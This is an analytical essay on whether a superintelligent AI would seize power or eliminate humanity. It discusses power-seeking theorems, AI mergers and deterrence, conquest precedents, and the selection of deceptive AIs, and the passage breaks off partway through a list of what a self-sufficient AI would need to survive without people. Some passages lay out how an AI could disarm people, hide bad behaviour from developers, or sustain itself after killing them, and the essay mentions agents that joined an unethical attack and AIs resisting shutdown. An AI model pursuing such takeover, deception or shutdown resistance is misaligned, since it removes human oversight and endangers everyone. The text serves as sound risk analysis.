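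Yudkowsky also argues against hoping for an easygoing AI that takes a little and stops. If a company built an AI that went into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, the company would consider it a failure and build another. This is a good reason to expect persistent AI, because customers pay for systems that keep working on hard problems. It is a weaker reason to expect AI without scruples, because customers also pay for systems that don't steal from them.

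### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the argument into mathematics. They describe the world as a Markov decision process, which is a set of states with rules for how each action leads from one state to another. Every state carries a reward. An optimal policy is a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible over time. They measure the power an agent has in a state s by

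POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

- R(s) is the reward for being in state s now.
- V*(s, γ) is the total reward that an agent starting from s collects if it acts optimally.
- γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1, and says how much a reward counts if it comes one step later.
- E means the average over the different reward functions that the agent might have.
- The factor (1 − γ)/γ stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

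Power is how well the agent could do from the next step on, averaged over many possible goals. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a shutdown state has a power of ½, the average of one such number. An agent that can move freely between two states and stay in the better one has a power of ⅔, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

The theorems work by shuffling rewards among states. If an agent can end up in a shutdown state, a library or a workshop, with rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward therefore avoids shutdown in the other four. With 1,000 places besides shutdown, it would choose shutdown in only 1 of every 1,001 orders.

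Turner and colleagues prove general results of this kind. They consider the different ways of shuffling a reward function's values among the states. Under certain conditions on the layout of the states, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the action that keeps more options open as favour the alternative. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, death leads to a single final state, while staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghosts, including many unrelated to the game's score.

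These results concern optimal policies in finite worlds. No real AI system is optimal, but Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over. They conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else, but say they do not yet formally understand when, or even whether, agents that seek power in their sense tend to disempower others. The theorems therefore give much stronger support to the claim that the chess robot would resist being switched off than to the claim that it would steal the world's resources.

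Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims. The first is that power would help agents reach many different goals. The second, which is stronger, is that many agents will therefore pursue power. Concluding that they will displace humanity requires a third claim, that they will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad uses money as an example. It would help him with many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

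Thorstad has several objections to using the theorems to support the third claim. The simplest is that an agent's reluctance to be switched off does not show that it wants to disempower anyone. An agent that wants to keep its options open may even have a reason to leave people in charge of their own lives. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans could close off options because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

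Another objection concerns how the states are counted. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland has 1,000 states and the rest of the world has two, Dreamland contains the best state in 99.8 per cent of shuffles. By the same mathematics, most agents will then go to Dreamland and stay there. A defender could answer that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but then we can no longer infer much about what the agent will do from the number of states. The Legg–Hutter score has a similar weakness, since its results depend on the choice of reference machine.

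Thorstad also doubts that shuffling an agent's preferences can show which goals it is likely to have. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. Most shuffles of those preferences would make him a criminal, but he did not become law-abiding by chance. Training, like upbringing, does not produce values at random. Turner and colleagues partly agree. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they think this may be hard.

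So the outcome depends on what training does, and Thorstad's evidence on this point is weaker. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a system can recognise what is right, or say it when asked, and still do something else. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident recognised that their attack was unethical and joined it anyway.

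*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that power often leads to useful results, which earn rewards. If developers punish the power-seeking they see, training might then teach a system to seek power discreetly, or only where nobody is watching closely.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds an important truth in the convergence argument, but says the argument is more likely to predict what agents do if they have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. That seems right, because an agent that could gain only a little power has to weigh it against the effort of getting it, whereas total control might serve nearly all of its aims at once. The strength of the motive to seek power therefore depends partly on how large a lead one system can gain.

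### Three reasons for destroying others

An agent that wants resources might destroy others because their matter is useful, because they are a threat, or because it does not bother to avoid killing them.

Human bodies are a poor source of matter. Eight billion people weigh about 400 million tonnes, roughly one part in 15 trillion of the Earth. *On eating the sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. The land, water and sunlight that people use are much more useful than their bodies, at least to a system that still depends on the Earth. These resources would give the system a reason to kill people only if it wanted everything, or more than it could easily get elsewhere, and if it would gain more than it lost by taking them.

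People could be a threat to a dominant system because they can cut cables, bomb data centres or build a second superintelligence. Bostrom says that humans "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources". However, a threat is a reason to kill people only if there is no safer way to deal with it. If a system estimated a 5 per cent chance that people would one day stop it, and a 2 per cent chance that an attempt to kill them all would fail and lead to its own destruction, killing them would look safer than leaving them alone. But if it could take away their weapons and advanced chips with a total risk of 1.5 per cent, disarming them would be safer still.

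Fear therefore gives a system a stronger reason to disempower people than to exterminate them. Fear is most dangerous while the two sides are fairly evenly matched, because a system that was far ahead could easily guard against people. This motive endangers rival AI systems more than people, and hardly endangers bacteria.

Death as a side effect requires the fewest assumptions about the system's goals. The system only has to change the world on a large scale, for instance by building so much industry that the waste heat makes the Earth unliveable, and care too little about the harm to avoid it. It need not want anyone dead or gain anything from their deaths. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares says that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Of the three reasons, only this one could plausibly apply to most plants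 and animals, since few of them threaten anyone or contain much that a machine would need.

All three reasons are weaker for as long as the system needs human workers to keep its machines running.

### Seizing a rival or merging with it

A dominant system would have a stronger motive to absorb other AI systems than to absorb people, provided that it could take their chips intact. If a system with 60,000 chips broke into a rival's 40,000 and replaced the rival's software with copies of itself, it would grow by two-thirds and remove a competitor. It could not do the same with people, because killing them destroys most of what they can do and nobody can load a new mind into a human brain. A rival could weaken this motive by arranging for its chips to lock or destroy themselves if anyone broke in.

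Seizure keeps the rival's hardware and discards its goals. Two agents might instead merge by agreement and keep something of both. The usual proposal is that they build a joint successor, or rewrite themselves, to rank plans by a weighted sum of their goals:

combined score = w × (A's score) + (1 − w) × (B's score).

Here w, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of agent A's goal. In one example, A likes observatories, B likes forests, and each scores two plans out of 100.

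| Plan | A's score | B's score | Combined, w = 0.5 | Combined, w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observatories nearly everywhere | 100 | 20 | 60 | 84 |
| Forests with some observatories | 70 | 80 | 75 | 72 |

With equal weights, the successor chooses the forests. It switches to the observatories if A's weight is more than two-thirds. As long as both weights are positive, it will never choose a plan if A and B both prefer another available plan.

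The weights depend on what each side could get without a deal. Suppose A and B are equally likely to win a war, and the damage would leave the winner with a world worth 70 on its own scale and the loser with nothing. War is then worth 35 to each. Both would prefer the forest plan to war, but B would fight rather than accept the observatories, so it will refuse any weight for A above two-thirds. If B had only a 10 per cent chance of winning, war would be worth 7 to it, and it would accept even the observatories. A merger can therefore spare both sides the damage of a war and still give the weaker one very little.

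Each side also has to verify that the other is honest, and this is hard in at least three ways:

- A may not know what B really wants. B could exaggerate how much it hates observatories in order to pull the combined score towards forests.
- A needs to know that the successor will actually follow the agreed goal, which matching digital fingerprints cannot show.
- B could keep a secret copy of its old self, with some hidden chips, and attack after A has given up its own.

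Bostrom suggests that an agent could make honouring its commitments one of its final goals, and let others check that it had done so. Agents that could do this could enforce deals with one another. Nobody can yet read a large model's goals from its weights with confidence, so this remains a possibility for systems that understand themselves much better than we understand today's models. Until then, two agents could hand over their resources in ten equal stages. A side that cheated early would gain only a tenth of the total, although the temptation to cheat would return at the last stage.

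People would find it hard to join such a merger, because a machine cannot inspect a human brain to learn a person's goals, and people cannot rewrite their goals on demand. If people also had little power to resist, two AI systems might settle their differences peacefully and give humanity's interests no weight.

### Trade with a machine that is better at everything

Some people argue from comparative advantage that an ASI would trade with humans instead of removing them. The economist David Ricardo showed that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

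Suppose a machine can make 60 batteries or 30 cables in an hour, and a person can make 1 battery or 3 cables. The machine is better at both, but it gives up 2 batteries for each cable it makes, while the person gives up only a third of a battery. If they trade one battery for one cable, the person can work for an hour, make 3 cables and exchange them for 3 batteries, three times as many as he could have made himself. The machine gives up 3 batteries for the 3 cables, instead of the 6 it would have given up to make them itself. Both would still gain if the machine were a million times better at both tasks.

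The calculation assumes that the person is there to trade. It leaves out the food, land and energy he needs to live, which the machine might also use. If he can produce 5 units a year on a plot of land and needs 2 of them to eat, he can pay at most 3 in rent. A machine that could produce 50 units on the same plot, at a running cost of 10, could pay up to 40. A landlord who wanted the most rent would choose the machine, leaving the person with no place to make his cables.

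Yudkowsky compares people to horses, which could still pull carts after the car arrived but were often no longer worth the cost of their hay. His comparison is most persuasive if machines are cheap to copy. The machine in the example trades because its time is scarce. If a second machine could do the same work as a person and cost 1 unit a day to run, no employer would pay a person more than 1 unit a day, even if that was too little to live on.

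If the person owned the plot, he could rent it to the machine for 20 units a year and live four times as well as he did by farming. The machine would still keep 20 units after paying the rent and its running costs, so both would be better off. People with enough land, shares or other property might live very comfortably without producing anything machines would buy.

But the machine could take the plot without paying rent. It would gain from doing so if its losses, including the risk of punishment and the loss of future partners, were less than 20 units a year. Comparative advantage doesn't explain why a system that nobody could punish would respect property rights. Trade might protect people from a machine that was better at everything, but only if something else already protected their property.

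### Would it spare humanity if the cost were small?

Others hope that an ASI would have so much that it would leave the Earth alone, but Yudkowsky argues that being able to spare the Earth easily would not give it a reason to do so. He takes the extreme case of a system that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. The Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so the system would lose almost nothing by leaving a gap for it. He compares this to asking a man with $170 billion for $77. The man could easily afford it, but he doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it.

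He is right about a system completely indifferent to people, but Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, disputes whether the indifference would be complete. If a system valued humanity's survival at even a billionth of everything it could obtain, it would leave the gap, because it would give up less than half that amount by doing so. An AI that learned from human writing might well pick up a slight respect for creatures that already exist. Christiano still considers takeover very dangerous, and has put the chance that it would kill billions of people nearer to 50 per cent than to 99.

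Soares replies that a system might care about something that only resembles human welfare. For example, it might want contented creatures and find that small artificial ones take fewer resources to keep than people. People would also have to compete with everything else it cared about slightly. These doubts are reasonable, but they give both sides reason to be less confident. Nobody knows how to predict whether training will produce a billionth part of concern for humans, and no experiment on today's models can measure so small an amount.

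Sparing people might also require a much larger sacrifice at first. Before a system could reach the rest of the solar system, protecting the Earth's climate might mean giving up a large share of its industry. A system with no rivals that planned a billion years ahead could wait, since a year's delay would take up about a billionth of that time, but a system racing another AI could lose everything through the same delay. A slight concern for people would therefore protect them better under one secure ruler than among several competing systems.

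Deterrence could lead a system to spare others even if it cared nothing for them. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the idea that an agent could make its threats credible by adopting a taste for retribution, even when retaliating harmed the agent itself, and letting others see it. If people had a 1 per cent chance of destroying a tenth of a system's resources in revenge, the system would lose a thousandth of its resources on average by attacking them. It would leave them alone if it stood to gain less than that. However, people who can do such damage are also a threat, so the system would have a reason to disarm them first. To deter it, they would need weapons that it could not find or disable, even though it would be better than they are at finding things.

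The system might also fear someone more powerful than itself. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence might think it quite likely that it was in a computer simulation run by another superintelligence, and it might treat people well in case it was being tested. It might also keep them in case some distant civilisation would trade something for them. Soares doubts that enough simulators or aliens would care about humans in particular. An imaginary observer could also reward cruelty as easily as kindness, so the same argument could justify harming people.

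Living things might instead be worth keeping for the information they contain. A forest or a city is the result of a long history that no one can run again, and an ASI might want to study it. Soares replies that it could record people's brains, destroy the originals and keep the recordings in case anyone ever wanted to buy them. Some information is easy to store. A human genome has about 3 billion letters, which fit into 750 megabytes, so everyone's genomes would fit into about 6 billion gigabytes even without compression. But a record of a forest is not enough to show how the forest will respond to a new disease, and a system that could not simulate this accurately would need a living forest. Curiosity is a reason to preserve samples of life, but a system could satisfy most of it with a few nature reserves and a few thousand people.

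## Evidence from biology and history: when one kind displaces another

People have displaced a great deal of wildlife that they had nothing against, even though they also keep nature reserves. Displacement without hostility is common in biology, and scientists can observe it in a test tube.

### Competition for the same food

In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause asked whether two species that live on the same food can share it indefinitely. He grew two kinds of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that eats bacteria, and gave each tube the same amount of food every day. Grown separately, *P. aurelia* levelled off at 105 units of volume and *P. caudatum* at 64. When he grew them together, they were using all the food by the fifth day, and the tube held about 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum*.

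Neither species attacked the other, but *P. caudatum* still died out. Each day Gause removed a tenth of the mixture to count the organisms in it. *P. aurelia* multiplied faster, so it replaced its losses and also took some of the food that had supported its rival. This is an example of competitive exclusion, the principle that two species that depend on exactly the same limited resource cannot coexist indefinitely in constant conditions.

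Which species won depended on the conditions. The bacteria in these tubes released waste that held *P. caudatum* back. Without those bacteria, either species could win, because *P. caudatum* multiplied faster but *P. aurelia* tolerated waste better. *P. caudatum* could also live alongside a third species, *P. bursaria*. Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?* explains that *P. bursaria* ate mainly yeast, while the other two ate mainly floating bacteria.

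The Lotka–Volterra competition equations describe such contests:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁)/K₂)

- N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, and dN/dt is how fast each one is changing.
- r is how fast a population grows when it has plenty of room.
- K is the carrying capacity, the size at which a population levels off when it lives alone.
- α₂₁ is the competition coefficient, which measures how much one member of species 1 holds back species 2, compared with one more member of species 2. The coefficient α₁₂ measures the effect in the other direction.

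Suppose species 1 has a carrying capacity of 1,000 and species 2 has one of 500. If both coefficients are 1, the two species compete for everything. Species 1 grows until their combined population reaches 1,000, but species 2 shrinks once it passes 500, so species 2 dies out.

If both coefficients are 0.4, the two species' needs overlap less. The populations then stop changing when N₁ + 0.4N₂ = 1,000 and 0.4N₁ + N₂ = 500, which gives about 952 of species 1 and 119 of species 2. The weaker species loses about three-quarters of its numbers but survives, even though it has not become better at anything.

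Overlap in needs therefore matters as well as superiority, but a large enough superiority can make even a small overlap fatal. Species 2 survives only if α₂₁ is less than K₂/K₁, which is 0.5 in this example. If species 1 had a carrying capacity of 10,000, the limit would fall to 0.05, and species 2 would die out with an α₂₁ of 0.4.

### Do AI and living things need the same resources?

An AI system needs electricity, metals, cooling and space for its machines, but not food or oxygen. Much of what it needs could come from deserts or bare rock where few people live. At a small scale, the overlap with the needs of living things is modest.

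The overlap could become large in the use of energy. Gause quotes the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who thought that living things struggle over the usable energy in sunlight rather than over raw materials, which are plentiful in air, water and soil. A solar farm in a desert takes little sunlight that other life would use, but one that covered the world's wheat fields would take nearly all the light the wheat needs. An AI that ran on nuclear power would have less reason to spread over farmland.

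One species can also suppress another through its waste. In experiments with two kinds of yeast, Gause found that growth stopped because alcohol built up, while there was still food left. When oxygen was scarce, a given volume of the first yeast limited the second's growth about three times as much as the same volume of the second yeast did. With more oxygen, this fell to 1.25 times. Similarly, an industry that didn't compete with people for food could still displace them if it heated or poisoned the places where they live.

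The coefficients can also change as populations grow. For the first few days, while food was plentiful, *P. caudatum* grew slightly better with its rival than without it. The rival began to harm it as food ran short. AI could similarly make people richer for years and then start to compete with them for land and power. The result shows why a good start is weak evidence of lasting coexistence, but single-celled organisms are no evidence that AI will follow the same course.

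### What humans have done to other species

Humans are the closest living example of one dominant kind. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) is a census of all living matter, measured by the carbon it contains. Its figures, as reported in *The weight of human life on Earth* (Burke, 2018), are 0.06 gigatonnes for humans, 0.11 for livestock and 0.007 for wild mammals, out of about 550 for all life. Humans and their livestock therefore outweigh wild mammals by more than 20 to 1, but humans make up only about 0.01 per cent of living matter. Most of the rest is plants and bacteria.

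Later work by Milo's group follows mammals through time and measures the weight of whole bodies. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) and an account of it by the Weizmann Institute give these estimates, in millions of tonnes:

| | 1850s | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Humans and domesticated mammals | about 200 | about 1,100 |
| Wild mammals, on land and at sea | about 200 | about 60 |

The mass of wild mammals fell by about 140 million tonnes, while the mass of humans and their animals rose by about 900 million. Even if all of that loss had gone to humans and their animals, it would explain less than a sixth of their gain. Farming and industry produced most of the gain by getting much more food out of the land. A dominant newcomer can therefore increase the total and still leave others with much less than they had.

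The numbers for wild mammals are uncertain. Another team, led by Santini, estimated that just 158 species weigh 55 million tonnes, nearly as much as the Weizmann figure for all wild mammals. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, object that about 85 per cent of that weight comes from ten species, and that the method gives unreasonably high populations. Figures for prehistory are even less certain. Our World in Data puts the decline in wild mammals at roughly 85 per cent over 100,000 years, but *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* warns that people who repeat such comparisons have largely ignored how uncertain the starting point is.

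Extinction counts give a different picture from weight. According to *Circling the drain*, biologists have recorded slightly fewer than 700 of the more than 70,000 known vertebrate species, about 1 per cent, as extinct or extinct in the wild in the past 520 years. The true number is certainly higher, because many small animals have disappeared unnoticed and extinction often comes long after a population has collapsed. The paper also says that botanists class 40 per cent of plants as endangered. Still, most species have so far survived under a dominant one, many of them in much smaller numbers.

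Some species have done well under human dominance. Scientific American reports that wild boar benefited when people drove out predators such as wolves. Cattle and chickens are enormously numerous because they are useful to us, though few people would want to live as a farmed chicken does. Those that survive under a dominant kind may have good, bad or restricted lives, and the size of their population does not show which.

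The comparison with AI is most useful for the second and third links in the chain set out at the start. Wild mammals declined even though humans never acted as one agent and mostly didn't want them gone. But humans have reasons for restraint that an AI might lack. We need insects to pollinate crops and microbes to keep soil fertile, and many people like animals.

### Absorption: the case of mitochondria

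In the clearest biological case of absorption, the absorbed lineage still survives. Mitochondria, the structures that release energy from food in animal, plant and fungal cells, descend from free-living bacteria. Well over a billion years ago, one of these bacteria began living inside another cell, an arrangement biologists call endosymbiosis, and its descendants have stayed inside cells ever since.

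Free-living bacteria typically have thousands of genes. Human mitochondria have 37, and only 13 of those carry instructions for proteins, although a mitochondrion contains about a thousand kinds of protein. The instructions for the others are in the cell's nucleus. Biologists think that many genes moved there in roughly this way:

1. A mitochondrion broke down, and a piece of its DNA ended up in the nucleus. The cell's other mitochondria still had their own copies.
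2. Occasionally a gene on that piece began to work in its new place, and its protein gained a short tag that directs it back into the mitochondria.
3. The cell now had two working copies of the gene, so the mitochondria could lose theirs without harm.

Other genes disappeared because the host already supplied what they provided. After enough of these losses, mitochondria could no longer live alone. Each step did little or no harm when it happened, and no single step was a takeover. People could lose their independence in a similar way if they hand one task after another to AI systems and then forget how to do those tasks.

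Biologists count this as one of the major evolutionary transitions, like the one that turned single cells into animals. Each animal grows from a single cell, so its cells are nearly identical genetically and have little to gain by competing. An AI that restored all its instances from one trusted original would have much the same protection against competition among them.

Writers can cite mitochondria as a merger because a mitochondrion dies with its cell, so what helps the cell usually helps both. Others, including Evans and colleagues, use such transitions to argue for plural intelligence, because the parts of the new whole stay distinct. Mitochondria keep some DNA, divide inside the cell, and sometimes have evolutionary interests that differ from their host's. In most flowering plants, they pass to the next generation through the seed and not through pollen, so they can still spread if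 the plant makes no pollen. Some plant mitochondria carry genes that stop pollen production, and genes in the nucleus have evolved to switch it back on.

Both readings are accurate, because one concerns shared fate and the other concerns internal structure. Neither is very reassuring to anyone who might be absorbed, since the bacterium lost its independence either way. But the host kept it only because it was useful, and most bacteria were never absorbed and remain among the most abundant organisms on Earth.

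### Conquest by a small force

Unlike other organisms, human conquerors plan their rivals' defeat. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that small forces with modest advantages have sometimes taken over large regions within a few years. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec empire between 1519 and 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque took key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

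Kokotajlo uses the conquistadors to argue that an AI could take over without being stronger than the rest of the world combined. He thinks their technology helped but was not overwhelming, because their enemies could kill armoured men and the conquistadors ran short of gunpowder. He gives as much credit to strategy and diplomacy. The Spanish and Portuguese had experience of overseas conquest, and the people they attacked had never faced anything like it. He thinks an AI with a similar advantage might not need new physical technology.

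By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied local warriors at the final assault on the Aztec capital. The Spanish were roughly 1 per cent of their own side, so the war looks more like a rebellion that they helped to lead. Kokotajlo thinks this supports his argument, because an AI might also win by advising one group of people against another, and because the Spanish later betrayed their allies and ruled over them. The case is therefore a poor precedent for one system beating a united world, though it is a reason to worry that the world may not be united.

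Other critics attribute most of the outcome to disease. Smallpox killed huge numbers of people who had no immunity and wrecked the Aztec army's chain of command. Kokotajlo replies that disease can hardly have cut an empire's strength by more than 90 per cent, so a force that took over a region 10,000 times its size would still have overcome odds of about a thousand to one. His critics answer that strength falls faster than population, because a society that has lost most of its leaders may be unable to organise a defence at all. That seems right, but we can't work out how much faster by simple division.

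Kokotajlo also points out that disease did not help Afonso. But Afonso mainly captured trading ports, which is far less than conquering a civilisation. Kokotajlo has since read several histories, and says in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that his overall opinion has not changed. In any case, the argument about disease does not clearly favour humans, since machines are immune to every human illness.

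The three conquests also leave out cases in which the weaker side survived. Japan faced much stronger Western powers in the 1850s, kept its independence and copied their technology within a few decades. It had time to learn, while the Incas had almost none. This suggests the speed of an attack matters as much as the size of the technological gap.

Conquest is better evidence for takeover than for elimination. The Spanish conquerors wanted gold, taxes and workers, so they needed most of the population alive. Disease killed people whose labour they wanted to exploit. An AI that could run its own mines would not have this reason to keep its subjects alive.

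### Would natural selection favour AIs?

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish. He reasons that natural selection may become a dominant force in the development of AI, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour.

For the first premise, Hendrycks uses three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks thinks AIs meet all three because different companies will build different systems, developers will base new models on old ones, and customers will copy whatever works best. He adds that AI generations could pass in minutes, so selection could change AIs far faster than it changes animals.

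His best illustration is a pair of business agents. One has the instruction "don't break the law" and the other "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent has every option the first has, plus a few more, so it will sometimes make more money, and competitors will feel pressure to copy it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats the argument and predicts that AIs "will simply be more fit than humans".

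Hendrycks supports his use of selection outside biology with the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies an individual leaves, a bar means an average, and Δ means a change. The first term, a covariance (Cov), represents selection and is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term covers changes made in copying, where E means an average over all individuals and Δz is the difference in the trait between an individual and its copies.

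Suppose half of all AI agents are willing to break the law, and they leave 1.1 copies each while the honest half leave 1. Selection alone raises the dishonest share from 50 to 52.4 per cent in one generation. But if developers retrain the copies and turn 5 per cent of the dishonest ones honest, the share falls to 49.8 per cent. The equation holds in both cases, so it shows that selection can operate on AIs, but not that selection will be stronger than deliberate correction.

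The main weakness in the first premise is that people choose which AIs to copy, as breeders choose which dogs to breed, and dogs are much friendlier than wolves. Hendrycks can answer that breeders can see the traits they are selecting, while an AI might only appear useful or honest. If developers could find and retrain only 3 per cent of the dishonest copies, the dishonest share would rise to 50.8 per cent, and the remaining dishonest copies would tend to be the best at hiding. Much therefore depends on how well people can detect bad behaviour.

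In the second premise, Hendrycks uses "selfish" for any behaviour that spreads an AI's information at the expense of humans, whatever the AI intends. By this definition, an AI that does a job well enough to put a person out of work is often selfish. Selection probably does favour this broad kind of selfishness, but an AI that is selfish in this sense may be no more dangerous than other machines that replace workers, such as combine harvesters. Hendrycks's argument for catastrophe also requires selection to favour deception and the pursuit of power, which is plausible where rules are weak but much less so where breaking them brings heavy penalties.

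Hendrycks's argument also fits badly with a single superintelligence. He expects many AIs, because different users have different needs and varied groups make better decisions. Selection needs variation, so one agent that controlled all copying could nearly stop selection, and Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented global coordination could do the same. If he is right, the danger comes from a population of competing AIs that displace people, as humans have displaced wild mammals.

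### Why no species has displaced all others

Life has existed for more than three billion years, and no species has displaced all the others. At least four reasons help explain this, and some apply more strongly than others to a designed system.

**Varied conditions.** Gause noted that nature contains many niches, and that a species that wins in one may lose in another. A body suited to the deep sea is useless in a desert. Varied conditions would protect other life much less from an AI, because a designed system could build a different machine for each place and run them all on one plan. They would still give some protection, because each machine would have to beat organisms that have adapted to that place for millions of years, or change the place until they could not live there.

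When a species becomes very common, it becomes a large target for parasites and predators, which can evolve with it. Identical copies of an AI would also share weaknesses that rivals could exploit. But an AI could repair a flaw in every copy within hours, whereas a useful mutation takes generations to spread through a species.

The members of a species also compete with one another, and none of them works to make the species rule the Earth. Natural selection doesn't favor a trait that is harmful now because it would help in a thousand generations. A unified AI could work toward ruling the Earth and accept early losses for much later gains, so the long record of coexistence among species is weaker evidence about AI than it first appears.

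The closest thing to a global takeover happened without a plan. More than two billion years ago, bacteria that lived on sunlight filled the air with oxygen, their waste product. Oxygen was poisonous to many of the organisms then alive and probably killed a great number of them. Their relatives still live where oxygen does not reach, in mud, deep rock and animal guts. Even a change to the whole atmosphere left refuges, though a system that searched for survivors would be harder to hide from.

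**Dependence.** Animals eat other organisms, and plants need microbes to recycle nutrients, so a species that destroyed all other life would lose what it needs to survive. When Gause added the predator *Didinium* to a tube of its prey, *Paramecium*, the predators multiplied, ate all the prey and then starved. An AI at present relies on people to mine its metals, make its chips and repair its power stations. If it killed them before it could replace their work, it would eventually fail for lack of parts and power.

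## Evidence from industry: what an AI would need to survive without people

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a very capable AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, replied on its blog that such an outcome would probably doom the AI too, since both sides can lose a war.

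### Would killing everyone be suicide?

The data centres that run AI depend on people for electricity and chips. The power stations that supply the grid need human operators and a steady supply of spare parts, which other people make. Chips also wear out. AI Impacts puts the life of a graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that runs most AI, at about five to seven years. Making a new one takes one of the most complicated supply chains in history, in which only a few firms can do each step. Much of the knowledge exists only in engineers' heads, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

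AI Impacts considers four objections:

- The AI could work out how to do everything itself. AI Impacts answers that it could not be confident of this without practice, so it would be gambling its future on skills it had never tested. Robots with perfect hands would not be enough either, since most people have good hands and still cannot make a chip.
- It could practise first. People would then have a fair chance of noticing, because it is much easier to see that an AI is making semiconductors than to see that it is lying about its goals.
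- It could enslave or persuade the people who have the skills. But it would need all of them, and they live in many different countries.
- It might not care whether it survived. AI Impacts says that an AI with no long-term goals would also have less reason to seize the world's resources, though it admits that some humans commit murder-suicide.

An AI that depends on people has a strong reason not to attack them if it can safely wait, but a weaker one if it expects them to shut it down. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of surviving if it leaves people alone, and a 20 per cent chance if it kills them and tries to run the power stations itself. Killing them doubles its chance of survival, even though it will probably still fail. An AI might also attack because it overestimates its ability to manage without people. Dependence therefore makes an attack less attractive without ruling it out,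 and it stops protecting people once the AI no longer needs them.

In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that an AI would need people for more than zero days, and he thinks the number of days is an interesting question. He complains that the post does nothing to answer it, because it doesn't approach the problem as an AI trying to solve it would. As a result, he says, the post leaves out obvious partial remedies and makes the difficulties look bigger than they are.

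One such remedy is to start small. An AI in a world without people would not have to keep the whole grid running. It might begin with a few chips, some solar panels and batteries, and a couple of robots that scavenge for more. Each chip and panel they found would let it run another copy of itself. This could work if the equipment people left behind lasted until the AI learned to make its own.

### How long a stock of chips would last

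Suppose that a fraction f of all chips fails each year and nobody makes any more. The share still working after t years is then

(1 − f)^t.

The table shows the result for three assumed failure rates. If chips failed at a steady rate and lasted six years on average, about 15 per cent would fail each year.

| Chips failing each year | Time until half are left | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years | Time until 1% are left |
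|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 60% | 36% | 90 years |
| 15% | 4.3 years | 20% | 4% | 28 years |
| 30% | 1.9 years | 3% | 0.1% | 13 years |

An AI that started with 10 million chips and lost 15 per cent of its remaining chips each year would have about 2 million after ten years and 390,000 after twenty. It would lose most of its computing power within a decade, just when it most needed to solve hard engineering problems.

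An AI with 10 million chips could make them last much longer by keeping most of them in storage. If it ran only 100,000 at a time, it would need 15,000 replacements a year, and the other 9.9 million would last 660 years if none deteriorated in storage. Some would, so the true figure is lower, but the AI could probably make a large stock last for decades. It could also improve its software so that each chip did more work.

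Other supplies may therefore run out before the chips do. The chips need electricity and cooling, and the robots that maintain those systems need motors, batteries and bearings, which also wear out. An AI could stockpile these parts too, but it would need space, transport and working robots to do so. Any stockpile would eventually run out, so the AI would have to build an industry to make replacements before then.

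### What a self-sufficient AI would have to do

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, along with their chips, factories, power supply and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She offers this as a more concrete milestone than AGI, a term she thinks is easy to water down.

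With hardware like today's, the AI systems would have to do at least six kinds of work:

1. **Repair.** Robots would have to maintain the buildings, cables and cooling systems, and one another.
2. **Power.** They would have to keep power stations and the grid running, and build new ones in order to grow.
3. **Mining.** Chips require extremely pure quartz, which comes from specialised mines.
4. **Wafers.** Factories turn the quartz into silicon wafers, the thin discs on which chips are made.
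5. **Lithography.** Very precise machines use light to print the circuits onto the wafers.
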